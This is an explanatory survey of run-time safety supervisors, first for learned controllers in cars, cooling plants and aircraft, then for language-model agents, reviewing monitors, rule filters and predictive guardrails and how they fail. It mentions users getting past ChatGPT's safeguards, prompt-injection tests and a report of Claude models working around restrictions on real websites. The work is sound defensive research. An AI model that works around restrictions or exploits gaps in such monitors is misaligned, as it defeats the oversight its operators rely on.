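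The supervisor's safe set came from the same kind of backward search as the drone's table. A program divided the track into 2.5 cm squares and the car's heading into 41 angles, and tried nine steering angles from each state. As the car drove, the supervisor predicted where each proposed steering angle would take it. If the predicted state was not in the safe set, a standard path-following controller steered towards the centre line instead.

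Training took two laps, or about 800 steps and roughly 80 seconds of driving, spread over ten minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its networks. The car never crashed. The policy's only reward was −1 for each intervention by the supervisor, so the sum over 20 steps could range from −20 to 0. The supervisor overruled most of the policy's early proposals, but it intervened much less after about 400 steps and rarely by the end.

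The proof behind this record has two gaps. The search shows that every remaining state has a safe steering angle, but the path-following controller does not have to choose it, and the supervisor does not check the controller's choice. The model also omits disturbances and sets the car's sideways slip to zero before each prediction. These simplifications are probably accurate enough at 2 m/s, and Evans and colleagues leave high-speed racing to later work. They report no test under conditions outside the model's range.

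They then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator.

| On the training track | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Real car: distance per lap | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Real car: lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Real car: mean steering angle | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
| Simulated car: mean steering angle | 0.30 rad | 0.03 rad |

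Evans and colleagues credit the improvement to training on the real machine, which avoids the mismatch between simulator and car. The last row suggests another cause, because the second policy also steered far more smoothly inside the simulator, where there was no mismatch to avoid. The first policy was rewarded for progress along the track and for finishing laps, while the second was only penalised for interventions. The smoother driving may simply come from training with a supervisor that steers towards the centre line whenever the car strays.

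In separate simulations on four tracks, policies trained with a supervisor and tested without it finished 95% of their laps on one track and crashed on the other 5%. Conventionally trained policies finished 70%.

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, do a predictive filter's planning before the trial. Their program uses model predictive control to find all safe state-action pairs. During training and use, the filter projects each proposed action onto this set, so it does not have to compute a complete plan before every command. This helps with machines that need commands at a high rate.

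They tested the filter on a nonlinear laboratory rig and report that the policy explored safely and converged. The rig has only one joint, which makes it easier to calculate everything in advance. The test shows that the method can run on a real machine, but neither it nor the demonstrations with Zhang and colleagues' humanoid provide a failure rate.

### Cooling plants run by a learned controller

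The cooling controller in Google's data centres is the best-known case of a learned controller working for months under limits that operators set. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier system, which had recommended settings since 2016 for staff to apply by hand, and a newer version that applied them itself. Every five minutes the newer version read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The program discarded low-confidence actions, checked the rest against the operators' list of limits, and sent the best to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits.

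If the system broke a limit anyway, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The older rules and heuristics remained available as a fallback, and staff could switch to them at any time. Gamble and Gao also say they confined the controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. They do not report how often a check rejected an action or how often the fallback or staff took over.

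They also do not call the system in Google's data centres reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source that shows more than predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Whether the label fits probably depends on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning. Their algorithm estimates the energy use that will follow from each action and picks a good one, as Q-learning would, and it never predicts the full next state. However, it looks ahead only a fixed time and learns from recorded results, so it also resembles ordinary prediction followed by a search.

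Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites, a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, excluding the first two hours after each switch between controllers. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

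They separated two kinds of limit. The 59 limits on actions, such as the range of a temperature setting, could be checked before acting, and the program never proposed anything outside them. The 24 limits on observations, such as the water temperature some time later, required a prediction. The program kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of several networks, σ measures their disagreement, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. The building's own control system ran further checks and could change the command. When no action was safe, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, the agent handed control back to the ordinary rules.

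This supervisor is only partly independent, because the networks that predict energy use also predict whether a limit will be broken. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its records often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. Their average error still looked good, but a filter that relied on such a network would rate a dangerous setting the same as a harmless one. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

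In use, the controller met the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Luo and colleagues could accept this because the customers tolerated small violations. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and some combinations of action limits left no permitted action. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had asked them to write that knowledge as formulas before, so several of the errors were in the specification. Trane and the researchers corrected them during the trial.

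*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a second Google system, which controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. Lazic and colleagues called it reinforcement learning, but it learned a linear model of the floor and planned with it, so it was not model-free. For safety, it kept each fan and valve within a range that past data suggested was safe and limited how far each could move in 30 seconds. Three hours of cautious random exploration within those ranges produced a better model than a week of the old controller's records, for much the same reason that Luo and colleagues' networks ignored the actions.

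### How the aviation standard divides the burden of proof

Operators have time to act when a cooling plant exceeds a limit for ten minutes, but not when an aircraft near the ground does. The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It sets out how run-time assurance can limit the behaviour of an aircraft that contains a "complex function", meaning software that engineers cannot verify by the usual methods. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is an example.

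The standard puts trusted parts around this complex function. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with predefined limits, and a switch decides whose commands reach the aircraft. When the monitor finds that a limit is at risk, one or more fallback controllers, which the standard calls recovery functions, take over. The developers must show that these parts, and the data they use, are as reliable as the possible harm requires. They do not have to show the same for the complex function, because the safety argument allows for anything it might do.

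That freedom places stricter demands on the other parts. For example, the car is 20 m from the wall at 12 m/s and needs 14.4 m to stop. If the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to detect a problem, the switch 0.1 seconds to act and the brakes 0.2 seconds to build up force, the total delay is 0.4 seconds. At constant speed, the car covers 4.8 m during the delay and stops with 0.8 m to spare. But if the policy is commanding +2 m/s² during the delay, the car covers 4.96 m, reaches 12.8 m/s and needs another 16.4 m to stop. It then hits the wall even though every part worked within its specified time.

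The monitor must trip early enough to allow for the worst possible command throughout the delay before the recovery function takes control. Its developers have to prove that it detects every approach to a limit in time and that it receives accurate data. The developers of the switch have to prove that it transfers control within its share of the delay and that the untrusted software cannot prevent the transfer. The proof for the recovery function has to cover every state in which the switch might hand over the aircraft, including difficult ones such as a steep bank at low speed. The people who train the policy do not have to prove it safe under this scheme, but a policy that constantly trips the monitor will complete few missions.

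F3269 gives developers a way to organise an argument, but it does not supply the safe set, and complying with it does not correct a wrong model. It describes switching to a complete fallback, which corresponds to replacement. Developers who use projection need a further argument, because the executed action still depends on the policy's proposal.

### Learned pilots and learned drivers

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that other software can fly it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in April 2024 that learned agents had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including close-range mock combat against a crewed F-16. DARPA referred to machine learning in general, but at least some of the agents were trained with reinforcement learning, as was the winner of the simulated contest that DARPA held in 2020 to prepare for the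 programme.

The aircraft also has a kind of supervisor, which disconnects the experimental software if it exceeds preset limits and returns the aircraft to its ordinary flight controls, with safety pilots on board to fly it. DARPA said that the pilots did not have to switch off the agents during the mock combat. Because this supervisor replaces the agent with a human pilot, the flights support the general arrangement more than any theorem about safe sets. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system.

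Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would pair a learned system, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, with a conventionally built system that runs in parallel and keeps those decisions within safety limits. This division of labour resembles the design studied here, but the evidence that the learned system was trained by reinforcement learning is weaker. Nvidia calls it "end-to-end", a term that describes the network's inputs and outputs, and such networks often learn mainly by imitating recorded human driving. Nvidia has used reinforcement learning in the later training of Alpamayo, a driving model it released for other developers, but this does not establish how the software in customers' cars was trained.

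The system in the CLA is also a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. If the car avoids a collision, the learned driver, the conventional system or the person may have been responsible, and an accident count does not show which.

### What a service record can show

Short trials give little evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in a time T is exp(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so a record without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/T. For the 80 seconds that the racing car spent learning, this limit is 135 crashes an hour. Even 21 flights of an unchanged aircraft without a serious failure would rule out only failure probabilities above 13% per flight. On US roads about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive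 about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

Even those miles count fully as evidence only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. During Luo and colleagues' trials, engineers changed the software, temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when recalibrated, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not say how much of that growth came from learning, software repairs or cooler weather. Both tests also ran between seasons, so they include little of the hottest weather, when a cooling plant has the least spare capacity.

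Operators also choose what to measure. Google's figure of 30% compares the controller with its data centres' past performance, whereas Luo and colleagues compared theirs with a rule-based controller that engineers had just retuned. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. Safety figures are scarcer than savings figures, and Luo and colleagues are unusual in reporting how well both their controller and the old one met each limit. The comparison shows that some of the limits were wrong.

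A more useful record would list each proposed action, each executed action, the reason for any change and every human takeover. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much the supervisor contributed to a year without failures.

Human staff who catch a supervisor's mistakes make its safety record look better, and this effect is easy to miss. Suppose a supervisor lets through one dangerous action every 1,000 hours, and staff catch nine out of ten of them. The published record then shows one failure every 10,000 hours. If the operator removes the staff to save money, the failure rate rises tenfold, even though the policy, the supervisor and the model are unchanged.

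## Arguments and early tests for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by running commands, filling in web forms or sending messages, and a large neural network trained mostly on text chooses each step. Suppose someone asks the agent to free up disk space, and it proposes to delete a folder of old logs. While the car's supervisor could judge an acceleration of +2 m/s² from a speed, a distance and a braking strength, the agent's supervisor would have to know which programs read the logs, whether a copy of them exists, and whether an auditor will ask for the logs next year.

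Some researchers nevertheless propose using such a supervisor for AI systems far more capable than today's. Others have tested simpler versions on existing agents.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In the delivery drone example, the grid and the wind were the world model, the ban on hitting the building was the specification, and the backward search was the verifier. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI system works internally.

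Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want. Rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets are near the bottom, at level 2. Ordinary testing is also near the bottom of the scale for verifiers. A strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8 out of 10, where the engineers know how much they have left unchecked.

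The first argument for the proposal is that testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers inputs that no tester thought of, including those an attacker chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

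Checking may also stay manageable as AI improves, because a world model may be simpler than the policy that acts in the world, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Engineers could reuse the model and the specification for each new AI system, so developers would save less by skipping the check. Regulators and the public could also read and dispute the assumptions, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

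### People, harm and missing routes

Unlike chess, an office has no complete set of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and reply that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee requires knowing ε, and it weakens as plans get longer. With ε at one in a thousand, it gives 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for one of 1,000, so a long task needs a very accurate model.

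They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. Making a plan work also takes less knowledge than proving it safe, because a proof has to rule out harm in every course of events that might follow, not just predict the intended one.

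People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case, as the drone's shield did with the wind. This removes the need to predict what people will do, but it makes the supervisor conservative. An email's recipient might forward it to a criminal, so a verifier that accounted for every possible response would let the agent send very little. Prototype cars designed for the worst case from other drivers had the same trouble merging onto a highway.

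The specification is a separate problem because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every case. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable system may satisfy it and still do the damage. For example, if the rule counts deleted files, the agent can overwrite files with blanks instead. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. It is hard to define correct pedestrian recognition for a car's camera software, but easy to say that the car must not hit a pedestrian.

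Even a good specification protects only against routes to harm that the world model includes. Attackers have broken into formally verified software by interfering with the hardware it ran on, which the proof did not cover. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to the hardware, comparing the world model's predictions with events while the system runs, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They would also approve a system for a limited time, so that the verifier has a shorter period to check. As with the car on ice, monitoring helps only if the mismatch appears while the backup can still act.

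Their most convincing reply is to start with narrow uses. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will not make certain pathogens. An AI system that translates programs between programming languages needs a specification requiring both versions to behave alike, and a world model that covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Such tasks have good models because people designed the systems involved or because the forbidden outcomes can be listed. A biologist still has to write the list of pathogens, and the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from it. Success in narrow uses also does not make the same language model safe when a company sells it as a general-purpose agent.

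### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple also launched a £59 million programme on these lines at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

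ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the next phase of its work on specialised AI for the gatekeeper because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, these were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access through a chat service. The page gives the reason for cancelling them as rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

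The programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This task is better defined than proving an agent's emails harmless, because a programming language specifies what each line of code does. Modelling human activity can be laborious. In the first round, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

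ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress, so the change does not show that the objections were right. But it leaves the gatekeeper without the large demonstration that was meant to persuade people.

### Rules without predictions

The supervisors that researchers have tested on language-model agents are much more modest. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes one that has no predictive model and instead enforces rules, each consisting of an event, a condition and a response. One rule applies whenever a simulated household robot is about to pour a liquid. If the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, the robot must stop, so it can water a houseplant but can't empty a mug over a laptop.

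The rules cut the share of hazardous instructions that the household agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the rules work as written but gives less reason to expect protection from a hazard that nobody described. A second experiment is a better guide to new cases. The language model o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios, and its rules caught 96% of the remaining household hazards and 87% of the remaining risky programs.

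The same study tested an agent that writes and runs code. In response to risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six had been flagged wrongly. Such rules examine the program's text, which leaves the kind of gaps that critics of world models worry about. For example, a rule that looks for the system command "rm" will miss a program that deletes the same file with Python's delete function.

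*ShieldAgent* (2025) automates more of the work by using a planner and a library of tools to decide whether each condition in a rule is true, so the check also depends on those decisions being right.

### Predicting what the agent usually does

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) describe a supervisor whose predictive model differs from the kind a shield uses. They record an agent at work and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Their program then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. Suppose on 30 recorded occasions with the stove on, the agent stayed in the kitchen 27 times and left 3 times. The program estimates the probability of leaving as (3 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 12.5%. The added numbers keep a possible event from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has recorded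 it.

From these estimates the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. Unlike a probabilistic shield, which calculates the lowest risk that any choice of actions could achieve, the monitor uses a model that contains no choices. The monitor's model describes the agent's behavior as well as the kitchen, so new recordings are needed if the language model inside the agent is replaced.

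Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on the small model GPT-4o mini. In most settings, the monitor ended the task when it predicted danger. In one setting, it instead added a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent decide what to do.

| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
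| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but cut completed tasks by 82%. Stopping is a poor fallback here because it ends the task even when one more action, such as turning off the stove, would have removed the danger. Warnings preserved most of the useful work, but a warned agent can still take the dangerous action.

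The only test in which Wang and colleagues directly measured false alarms used driving software that contains no language model. On safe drives, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. With the probabilities calculated in advance, a check on the household agent took less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states. But a model can reach 32 states with only five yes-or-no facts, and each additional fact can double the number.

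A theorem limits the error in the method's estimated probability. To guarantee an error within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 recordings, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues used 30 and present their results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice without that guarantee. More recordings would not help if the list of facts left out something important, such as that a pan is full of oil, because the model would then treat it like a pan of water.

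### Learning when it is too late to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply reachability to agents that perceive the world through text. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to estimate the safety value, which is the smallest margin that will occur if every later action is as safe as possible. The same model supplies the fallback action. The finished supervisor, ReGuard, is a safety critic like those used for robots, with text as its input. Training it required a simulator, but it contains no explicit model of the world.

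In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using a written description of the scene. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a similar controller that was given the exact state. As a monitor, ReGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible. But it flagged just 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover, so it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

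Pandya and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to recognise whether the next action would immediately cause a crash. Even with a good fallback controller, it barely raised the success rate, because it often detected danger too late to prevent a crash. Without a fallback controller, the classifier stopped the simulation whenever it predicted a crash. This gave it the lowest failure rate in the comparison, but a real moving car cannot stop instantly.

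In a further experiment, the supervisor had only indirect control. ReGuard was told the correct steering direction and had to persuade a second language model, which played a human driver, to follow it. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. With a simulated driver who listened only to urgent advice, it fell from 68% to 57%. Advice that is safe if followed may therefore provide little safety, so the supervisor's model has to include how the listener responds.

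The shopping test was easier to specify but very small. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version of the same model succeeded from five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded from seven without special training. For all these tasks, the researchers had a simulator that could reliably determine whether the outcome was safe, and they note that many agents work in areas where no such simulator exists.

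### Asking a language model what will happen

A language model can predict the effects of almost any action in words, without a simulator. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to supervise agents that operate a computer. For example, an agent setting up a project might propose changing the computer's main version of Python, which fixes the immediate problem but can break other programs that rely on the old version. The supervising model predicts the next screen and the longer-term effects of each proposal, and lists the written safety rules that these would break. Each proposal receives a score, and if none is acceptable, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

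Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two sets of tests, which included attempts to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in web pages. But the world model would be at level 1 and the specification at level 2 on the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues. Nobody can inspect how the supervising model reaches its predictions, and that model also interprets the rules.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such predictions contribute. The researchers tested four recent models on office-style computer tasks and simulated housework. Each model normally predicted the effects of its own proposals. The table compares agents without predictions to agents whose actions the supervisor could block. The first two result columns are scores out of 100.

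| Model | Computer tasks: obeying safety rules | Computer tasks: completion | Housework: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models obey the rules better in the computer tasks, but two of them completed clearly less work. In the housework tasks, only Gemini benefited from blocking. When the agents could consult the predictions but were free to ignore them, two of the four obeyed the computer-task rules less well than they did without predictions.

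The blocking version used 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as the unsupervised agent per computer task and 3.2 times as many per housework task, which increases both cost and running time. *DreamGuard* (2026) also names high cost per action as a weakness of supervisors that use a language model to look ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the predictions with recorded runs. A predictor could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous steps, because most steps were harmless. Safety predictions also became considerably worse for steps further ahead, where a supervisor needs them most.

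Better predictions might not be enough, however. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. Even when they verified the predictions by running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. A sandbox test can show that deleting the logs causes no immediate error, but the supervisor also needs to know whether the agent can finish the task safely afterward.
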